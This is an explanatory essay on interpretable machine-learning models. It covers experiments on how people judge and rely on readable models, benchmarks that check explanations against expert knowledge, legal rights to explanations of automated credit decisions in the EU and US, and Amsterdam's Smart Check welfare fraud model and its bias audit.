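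### Rules that sound right

All of these methods make a model look more sensible to experts. This is useful when the experts are right, but people also accept explanations for reasons that have little to do with what they know about the subject.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. People gave good ratings to a rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave poor ratings to a rule based on the number of music recordings and companies in a city, although it also predicted well and contradicted nothing they knew.

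In the experiments, 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments. In the first experiment, people saw pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, and said which seemed more plausible. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. A positive correlation means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation |
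|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

The last two correlations were too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore showed no general preference for short rules, and in two subjects they preferred longer ones. The 250 judgments about mushrooms covered only ten pairs of rules, which makes that result less certain.

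Readers can find a rule convincing and still be slow to use it. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took longer with each extra line. But specialists may dislike short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute. In another study, students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject, but harder when they didn't. In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz (2024) still lists the idea that shorter rules are more understandable among the field's doubtful assumptions.

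### The conjunction fallacy

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and then said whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail fits Linda's description, and people judged how well it fitted instead of how likely it was.

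The comparison with rules is imperfect because adding a condition to a rule, which makes it apply to fewer cases, can also make its predictions for those cases more accurate. Someone may well be right to prefer "late payment and high credit use" to "late payment" as grounds for expecting a default. In these experiments, however, the longer rules were usually no more accurate, so people had no reason in the data to prefer them.

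People may also misread "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" normally means that both groups were invited, so a reader might think that a longer rule covers more cases. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to test whether people knew that all the conditions had to hold at once. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28). But the new questions also excluded far more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), and those who remained may just have been more careful.

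A third experiment showed people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points compared with 3 for the first. Across all the pairs of rules, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no clear difference.

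A lender could exploit both tendencies without lying. If every borrower with a late payment also has a loan and makes monthly repayments, the rule "flag anyone with a late payment" gives the same decisions as "flag anyone who has a loan, makes monthly repayments and has a late payment". The longer rule may sound more carefully thought out, and adding a percentage based on twelve borrowers would make it look precise.

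### Measuring agreement with experts

Researchers have started to measure how well explanations match expert knowledge. One approach uses knowledge that experts have already written down. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) compares models with the protocols that doctors follow, which are often written as rules.

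There is no such protocol for the pixels of a scan. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a list of pixels doesn't tell her. The FIX benchmark, whose name stands for "features interpretable to experts", tests whether software can group raw inputs into features that specialists recognise. It covers medicine, psychology and cosmology. Where experts have marked regions in an image, the score is based on

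overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Suppose a surgeon marks 120 pixels as unsafe to cut and the software groups 100 pixels, 60 of which are in the surgeon's region. Together the two regions cover 160 pixels, so the overlap is 60/160, or 0.375. On the FIX benchmark, popular explanation methods generally matched expert knowledge poorly.

T-FIX applies the idea to explanations written by language models in seven fields. It breaks each explanation into separate claims and scores them against criteria developed with specialists. This catches fluent explanations that rely on things no astronomer or surgeon would consider.

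Neither score measures fidelity. A pneumonia model could lower its predicted risk for patients with asthma while its explanation calls asthma a serious risk factor. A specialist would agree with the explanation, so it could score well, but the hospital would still send the patient home. Such benchmarks are therefore safe only with a test of fidelity. Otherwise, developers who optimise for agreement may train their systems to produce explanations that match experts' beliefs even when the model works differently.

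### What to do about a surprising rule

A rule that contradicts expert knowledge may come from an error in the data. In the pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the records and found no patients in that range. The hospitals had apparently entered 0 for everyone whose heart rate was normal, and 91% of patients had a recorded value of 0. Checking how many cases lie behind each part of a curve takes little effort and should come first.

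The rule may also correctly describe a model that nobody should use, as the asthma rule did. More data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that rule, so it was more useful to ask how doctors had treated patients with asthma. For chest pain and chronic lung disease, someone would have to check whether patients with these conditions really did get help sooner.

Finally, the model may have found something new. The risk of dying from pneumonia jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or their health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also say the second jump may not be real, and propose training the model on other samples to see if it persists.

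Such explanations are easy to think of. If the risk had fallen at 67, someone could have argued that pensioners have more time to see a doctor. An expert's explanation of why a curve seems right or wrong is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show whether the curve is correct. In the meantime, a hospital can remove the doubtful term from the model it uses to decide who goes home, and keep the original model for research.

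## Do people make better decisions when they can read the model?

A developer can take weeks to investigate a strange rule in a model, but a loan officer has only a few minutes to decide whether to follow the model's output for an applicant. She can err by following a mistaken output or overruling a correct one. Experiments since 2018 have found inconsistent benefits from readable models, which ought to help people avoid both errors, especially if the model's form is close to the way people already decide. In several of these experiments, people did worse when they could see how the model worked.

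### Simple procedures that rival regression

The lender's tree, which starts with late payments, is what psychologists call a fast-and-frugal tree. Every question in such a tree has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, and the last question has two. Three questions therefore give four end points and ten give 11, far fewer than an ordinary tree of the same depth can have. The version that starts with credit use doesn't qualify, because both answers to the credit question lead to another question.

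These trees save the clerk work. With the mix of applicants assumed earlier for this tree, only 20% reach the question about their job, so a clerk who has to phone the employer to confirm a start date makes one call for every five applicants. A weighted sum needs the date for everybody. The drawback of the tree is that later answers can't make up for an earlier one, so a late payment leads to a flag however good the rest of the application is.

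An equal-weight tally, by contrast, gives every condition one point. If the lender flagged anyone who met two or more conditions, the decisions would differ from the tree's only for applicants who had a late payment but met no other condition.

Such crude procedures can compete with regression because regression has to estimate every weight, and estimates from few cases are partly noise. Suppose the true relationship is

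y = 1.2·x₁ + 1.0·x₂ + 0.8·x₃ + noise

where the inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 4. A tally gives all three inputs the same weight, ideally 1.0. Its wrong weights add 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the average squared error, however much data there is. Each number that a method estimates from n cases adds roughly another 4/n. Regression estimates three weights and the tally only one, so the extra errors are about

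regression: 12/n  tally: 0.08 + 4/n

With 50 borrowers, these are 0.24 for regression and 0.16 for the tally. The two methods are equal at 100 borrowers, and regression is clearly better at 400, with 0.03 against 0.09. If each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the tally's fixed loss would halve, because inputs that move together can stand in for one another, and regression would need 200 borrowers to match the tally. A fast-and-frugal tree can benefit in a similar way if the developer orders the questions by judging each condition separately, which avoids estimating how the conditions combine.

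The advantage disappears when the true weights are very unequal. If only the first input mattered, with a weight of 3, the best tally would still give every input a weight of 1.0 and add 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 to the error. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple, transparent models were as accurate as complex ones. On the loan data of Lumadjeng and colleagues, however, the tally's area under the precision-recall curve was only about a third of the full equation's.

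People do seem to take such shortcuts. In a think-aloud study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, some of the students ignored the size of the weights and looked only at their direction, which is close to keeping a tally. This is a reason to expect that clerks can learn and apply a short tree or a tally, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will make better decisions when they see a learned model next to its prediction. A clerk who applies a tree only has to follow it, while one who receives a prediction has to judge when to overrule it. Simple procedures also work partly by leaving information out, and displaying a model gives the clerk more to read.

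### Visible weights and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people use a visible model in four online experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. The model used two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions for ordinary apartments were also the same, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

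In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worse than the other groups, including two that saw no weights.

Understanding the model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about as far from the model's predictions when they saw the simplest visible model as when they saw the eight-input black box. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference in confidence didn't affect their estimates and didn't recur in the second experiment. People with any of the models did better than people without one, but they would have done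 better still by copying the model's predictions.

The third experiment measured influence more directly. People estimated every price before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The measure, called weight of advice, is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the simple, visible model had no clear advantage over the eight-input black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no difference.

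Copying the model's prediction is a bad idea when the model makes a large mistake. The experiments included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 to the predicted price for the second and third bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
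| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. The researchers also considered that people who understood the model had just worked out a high price for themselves and may have stuck to it, while people without the weights wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout and guessed low. But the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and seeing the weights still did harm, so this second explanation can't fully account for the result.

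The warning helped, but giving it required knowing which apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find such cases. They had found the first model's weakness on these apartments by reading its weights, and say this would have been harder with a black box. The same visible model can therefore help an auditor find cases where it fails and hinder a loan officer assessing one applicant.

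### The same model as a score and as a rule

Readable forms other than linear weights may affect decisions differently. Two workshop papers by Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun address this. One of them, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), compared how people made decisions using a black box and using readable models. People who agree with a model may already have held the same view, so the study accounted for their prior beliefs and measured how much they relied on the model beyond what was reasonable given the information they had. Readable models could lead to overreliance, and the amount varied between models that most researchers would consider equally readable.

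The second paper, *What do we even know about interpretability?* by Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, presented one model in two logically equivalent forms, a score and a rule in disjunctive normal form. Such a rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which may contain several conditions joined by "and". The lender's scorecard and its rule ("a late payment, or both high credit use and under a year in the job") are such a pair. People relied more on the score, and their mistakes with it had worse consequences.

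When the score was made to look more complicated, with coefficients that weren't whole numbers, people behaved much like those who had the rule. The lender could do this without changing any applicant's decision by replacing its points of 2, 1 and 1 with 2.3, 1.1 and 1.2 and raising its threshold from 2 to 2.2. Whole-number points make a scorecard easy to use, but their total may look like a finished answer that people accept without thinking, whereas awkward decimals or a list of conditions may make them pause.

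These findings don't show which form the lender should choose. Relying more on the model helps when the model is usually right and the officer is often wrong, and in the apartment experiments people relied on the model too little in ordinary cases. The lender would have to compare the total cost of the decisions made with each form, including those where officers wrongly overruled the model.

### Practitioners with ready-made charts

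Training in machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the model and its data. Two groups got static charts, either GAM curves or SHAP charts, which divide a black box's prediction into contributions from the inputs. Two others got interactive tools built on the same methods. The 25 people in the control group got an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write much of the code for any charts they wanted.

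| Group | Time (minutes) | Correct answers | Reported effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM curves | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool with GAM | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

People with tools took about a fifth of the time and scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so blind guessing would give 40%. The groups with tools scored barely above that.

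Kaur and colleagues designed some of the wrong answers to be tempting. One question showed the contributions to the model's prediction for one person but cut off the prediction itself. The positive contributions outweighed the negative ones, so the model predicted an income above $50,000. Someone who glanced at the chart might choose "below $50,000" because of the large negative starting value.

Kaur and colleagues' explanation is satisficing, a term from research on the limits of human rationality that means stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. The static charts made an answer seem obvious. The interactive tools were tiring to use, so some people stopped using the tools' features and relied on what they already believed. In an exploratory analysis, prior experience didn't make people less likely to satisfice, and people who were less confident in their answers tended to be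 more accurate.

The difference in time is partly due to the control group having to find or write code, and times within that group varied enormously. By writing code, people may also have learned things about the data that the charts did not show. The experiment thus compares ready-made explanations with a more demanding way of working, and it provides little evidence about how explanations would help a loan officer, who would not be working in a notebook. Participants also answered questions about a model without having to use it to make a decision.

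### Mazes where checking pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations do help. They expected people to check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort, and tested this in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

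In some groups, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path, but solving a 50-by-50 grid takes far longer than following a highlighted line.

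The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line, and had to trace it through the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

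In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The fifth study let people choose between a higher payment without an explanation and a lower payment with one. They gave up more money for explanations of harder mazes, and more for highlighted paths than for written explanations. This choice measures how much people value an explanation separately from how often they rely on the AI.

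### The cost of checking

The core of this account fits in one inequality. Checking is worthwhile if

(q − a) · B > C

where a is the chance that the AI is right, q is the chance of being right after a check, B is the value of a correct answer, and C is the cost of checking. In the mazes, a was 0.8. If a check always led to the right exit, it raised the chance of success by 0.2, which was worth 10 cents with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one. The studies normally paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate the high bonus justified a check of 30 seconds and the low bonus one of less than a second.

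The inequality also implies that if the AI were right 99% of the time, the same 50-cent bonus would justify only a second and a half of checking. People would then reasonably accept most of the AI's few wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues would count each of these as overreliance, while Skirzynski and colleagues ask whether following the model was reasonable given the available information. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

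The effort needed to check an answer can explain why the maze paths helped and the apartment weights did not. If a path crosses a wall, people can see that the answer is wrong. The weights of a price model let people check only the model's arithmetic, which was correct. To find the mistake, they had to notice that an apartment with one bedroom had three bathrooms, and to know that buyers wouldn't pay $700,000 for the extra two. The weights gave them more to read but didn't make the unusual number of bathrooms easier to notice, while the warning drew their attention to it.

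A loan officer is in the same position as the people with the apartments. She can add up our applicant's points in seconds and confirm that the total is 2, but neither the total nor any explanation of the model can prove whether the applicant will default. At best, she can notice a fact that the card leaves out, such as that the applicant's new job is really a promotion within the same company.

Skirzynski and colleagues found that a whole-number score was no safer than one with decimals, which suggests that easier explanations do not always reduce overreliance. Simple points make a model easier to apply but may not make its mistakes easier to find. Less effort did not lead to better results in the experiment by Kaur and colleagues either. The control group had to work hardest for their answers and did best, possibly because they had no ready-made answer to accept.

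This flexibility weakens the account, because unless researchers measure the effort of checking in advance, they can explain any result afterwards by saying that checking must have been hard or easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues fixed the difficulty of the mazes before they ran their first study, so that study is a real test. Their explanations of earlier experiments, like the one given here for the apartments, came after the results were known.

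### From an experiment to daily work

The participants in the apartment experiments received a flat payment of $1.00 to $2.50 and lost nothing if they overpriced an apartment. A loan officer may lose her bonus over a bad loan, and an applicant may lose a house. By the inequality, higher stakes should lead to more checking. But an officer also has a queue of applicants, so every minute she spends checking takes time from the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that people may weigh losses differently in high-stakes work.

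Short experiments also can't show what happens after months of use. People priced a dozen apartments or solved up to 30 mazes in the main part of each study. An officer who uses the same three-line scorecard all year will know it by heart, so reading it takes her no effort and she can give her attention to the applicant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw the beginning of such learning in a pilot for their third experiment, where people who had seen the two weights gave first estimates close to the model's prediction before it appeared on the screen. Repetition could equally make people careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that typical experiments consist of long series of decisions, which don't resemble many real situations and may themselves encourage complacency. An officer's day may also be a long series of decisions,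 so the same complacency could affect her.

Most of the participants were crowd workers, who have no special knowledge of the subject and whose careers don't depend on the answers. Professionals know more, but the doctors and medical students in the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), still relied too much on the model when they read written explanations.

The mazes were also an unusually favorable test of explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. But a surrogate for a lender's random forest can give a plausible reason for a wrong decision, and then even a loan officer who reads it carefully sees no flaw.

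### Changing the order of work

If the main problem is that people accept a ready answer, the lender can delay the model's answer or withhold it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking for the officer's own estimate first, so that she has to look at the applicant before the model. In their third experiment, which did this, visible weights no longer made the model's mistakes harder to correct. They also suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

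Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, went further and removed the recommendation. Lay people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges but no prediction. Le and colleagues calculated the evidence that a feature x gives for an answer h as

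weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 40% of expensive houses have excellent construction, compared with 10% of the others. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm, about 1.4, is the feature's weight. The weight is positive, so excellent construction is evidence for "high". A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. A lender's screen would list the evidence for and against both "flag" and "do not flag", and the officer would have to weigh it.

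People who saw the evidence for every answer made more accurate decisions and followed the model less often when it was wrong, but they also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. A third group saw only the evidence for the model's answer, without the answer, and ignored correct predictions more often than those who saw the evidence for every answer.

That drawback could be larger among professionals. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants. If the new procedure leads officers to correct three more of the ten mistakes but also overrule five more of the 90 correct predictions, the lender makes two more wrong decisions than before.

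## What must organisations show to the people their models judge?

A lender can decide how much of its model to show a loan officer, but a refused applicant may depend on what the law entitles her to see. In Europe and the United States, she can usually get an explanation of the decision, but rarely the model itself.

### A refused phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this was untrue. The score she received suggested very good credit, even though the agency's actual assessment had led to the refusal.

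The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and in 2019 a federal court found that the agency still hadn't done so properly. The agency provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what she was entitled to.

The dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision based solely on automated processing significantly affects them. The same court had held in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

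The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let them tell which of their data the organisation used. The organisation must provide this explanation even when the calculation is complex. The right exists so that people can contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

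Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process would meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that for a credit profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but it left that decision to the court in Vienna.

### Which forms would be enough?

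The judgment doesn't mention scorecards, trees or curves, but some of them fit its wording better than others. Suppose the lender automatically refuses anyone with 2 points or more on its card. It could write to our applicant: "You got 1 point because you use more than 80% of your credit limit and 1 point because you have been in your job for less than a year. We refuse applications with 2 points or more. If you had got only one of these points, we would have approved yours." This shows her which data the lender used, the actual procedure and what would have changed the result.

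The lender's equation is less suitable. A court might not call it complex, because it has only four numbers, but most readers would misinterpret the weights. The loan equation with 42 inputs that Lumadjeng and colleagues simplified would almost certainly fail. A list of 163 rules would probably also fail because it is a detailed description of all the steps, although the one rule that decided the case might be enough. With a GAM, the lender could list what each of the applicant's inputs contributed to her score and say which changes would lead to approval, without sending her every curve.

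She needs both parts. A letter that gives only a change might satisfy the Court, but interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest it could still mislead her about the reasons.

Surrogates have a more serious problem, because the explanation must describe what the organisation "actually applied". If a random forest refused our applicant and the letter quotes a rule from a surrogate tree, the letter describes a procedure the lender didn't use. The Court didn't consider surrogates, and a lender could argue that a faithful approximation conveys the forest's "principles". That argument is weakest when the surrogate would have approved the applicant, because the letter would then explain an approval she didn't get.

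### Trade secrets and the right to check

The expert the Vienna court had appointed wanted CK to receive something close to a complete scorecard, including the data used about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which everybody gets the same value. To let her check that this information was accurate, the agency would also have had to list scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers.

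The Court of Justice didn't require organisations to provide everything on this list. A separate part of the GDPR lets CK check her personal data for errors, and the agency must explain how its real assessment differed from the score it sent her. But the ruling doesn't guarantee her enough information to verify that explanation herself.

The agency had argued that trade secrets allowed it to say no more. Under the ruling, an organisation that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrets can limit an explanation, but an organisation shouldn't use them to refuse all information. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court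 must weigh the interests in each case.

An official who examines the model in confidence can therefore catch a false explanation that the applicant can't. For a very small model, though, explaining decisions comes close to disclosing the whole model. Eight letters to applicants with different combinations of answers would reveal the lender's whole decision table, while thousands of letters about a large forest of decision trees would still leave parts of it undisclosed.

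### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives refused borrowers a narrower right, but it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant is entitled to the specific reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

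The commentary also says that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Our applicant's letter could list just "credit use" and "length of employment". She can probably guess that her credit use is too high, but she won't learn that the limit is 80% or that fixing either problem would be enough. A scorecard makes such letters easy to write, because the reasons are the lines on which she got points. A lender that uses a forest needs another method to work out the principal reasons, and that method can get them wrong.

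### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains another right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for welfare. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

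Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a loan officer who consults a scorecard before refusing an applicant. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right's practical effect may therefore be limited. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

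The European Commission's text of *Article 13* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it performs for particular groups. The article doesn't require the provider to give any of this information to the applicant, and it doesn't prescribe a scorecard, a GAM or any other form.

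In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date of the sections containing Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

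| Duty | Who must inform whom | What they must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation to a person subject to a fully automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to the organisation using the system | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
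| US credit law | Lender to a refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Already in force |

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. The amended Act also generally exempts systems in use before those sections apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A lender could argue that a person refused credit in October 2026 therefore has no usable right, and the amended dates don't settle whether that is correct.

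If the right already applies, a lender that buys its model must give applicants an explanation now, but the supplier doesn't have to provide the information needed to interpret the model until December 2027. The lender would have to require that information in its contract or choose a model that its own staff can read.

### Why Amsterdam chose a readable model

None of these duties requires an organisation to publish its model. Amsterdam came unusually close with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Before that, an employee screened the applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In its register of algorithms, the city said it wanted to spare people unnecessary investigations and keep welfare affordable. It also promised that Smart Check would show which data had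 led to the label "investigation-worthy".

The city used an explainable boosting machine, whose separate curves suited that promise. Smart Check had 15 inputs and sent anyone with a score above 0.56 to an investigator, but it didn't reject applications itself. The inputs did not include gender or ethnic background, but the developers knew that other inputs could act as substitutes for them.

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model for bias, and journalists later examined it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. Lighthouse's findings appeared in 2025 in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Pulitzer Center names MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw as partners in the investigation.

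Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests for the city to run. The city ran them and returned totals broken down by characteristics such as gender, age and nationality. The journalists acknowledge that the city could have supplied false figures, though they saw no sign of this. The city also couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

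### Four ways to count mistakes

For the original model, the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published work out as follows.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who had done nothing to warrant one | 25.9% | 43.9% |

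All four rows describe the same model with the same curves. The first, second and fourth suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The third suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Some of these measures can't be equal at the same time. The share of a group that the model wrongly flags can be calculated in two ways:

share with nothing wrong × chance that such a person gets a flag = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

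Suppose two groups have an equal chance in the second position, but one contains more people with nothing wrong. The left side then differs between the groups, so at least one of the two numbers on the right must also differ. The curves don't determine which inequality to accept, so a developer has to choose.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row of the table. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so this burden should fall equally on every group.

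### The correction and the pilot

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the employees had been, though the employees had wrongly selected women more often than men.

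Developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had warranted an investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among people who had not warranted one. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared even worse.

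The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also failed at its main task, which was to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a problem. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a problem hardly changed compared with the old procedure. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

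The threshold explains part of this. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but employees had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real cases were positive, and the cases were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that a real case was investigation-worthy. The actual figure is uncertain because the 7% reflects the employees' judgment, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

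### What reading the curves could show

A resident who saw the 15 inputs could object to one of them or ask why a curve rose where it did. This is an advantage over a model nobody can read, and it doesn't require outcome data. But the curves don't show how often the model is wrong about women or parents, because that also depends on who applies and what investigators find. The city discovered the reversed bias by checking flagged applications, and it could have found the same problem in a random forest that way.

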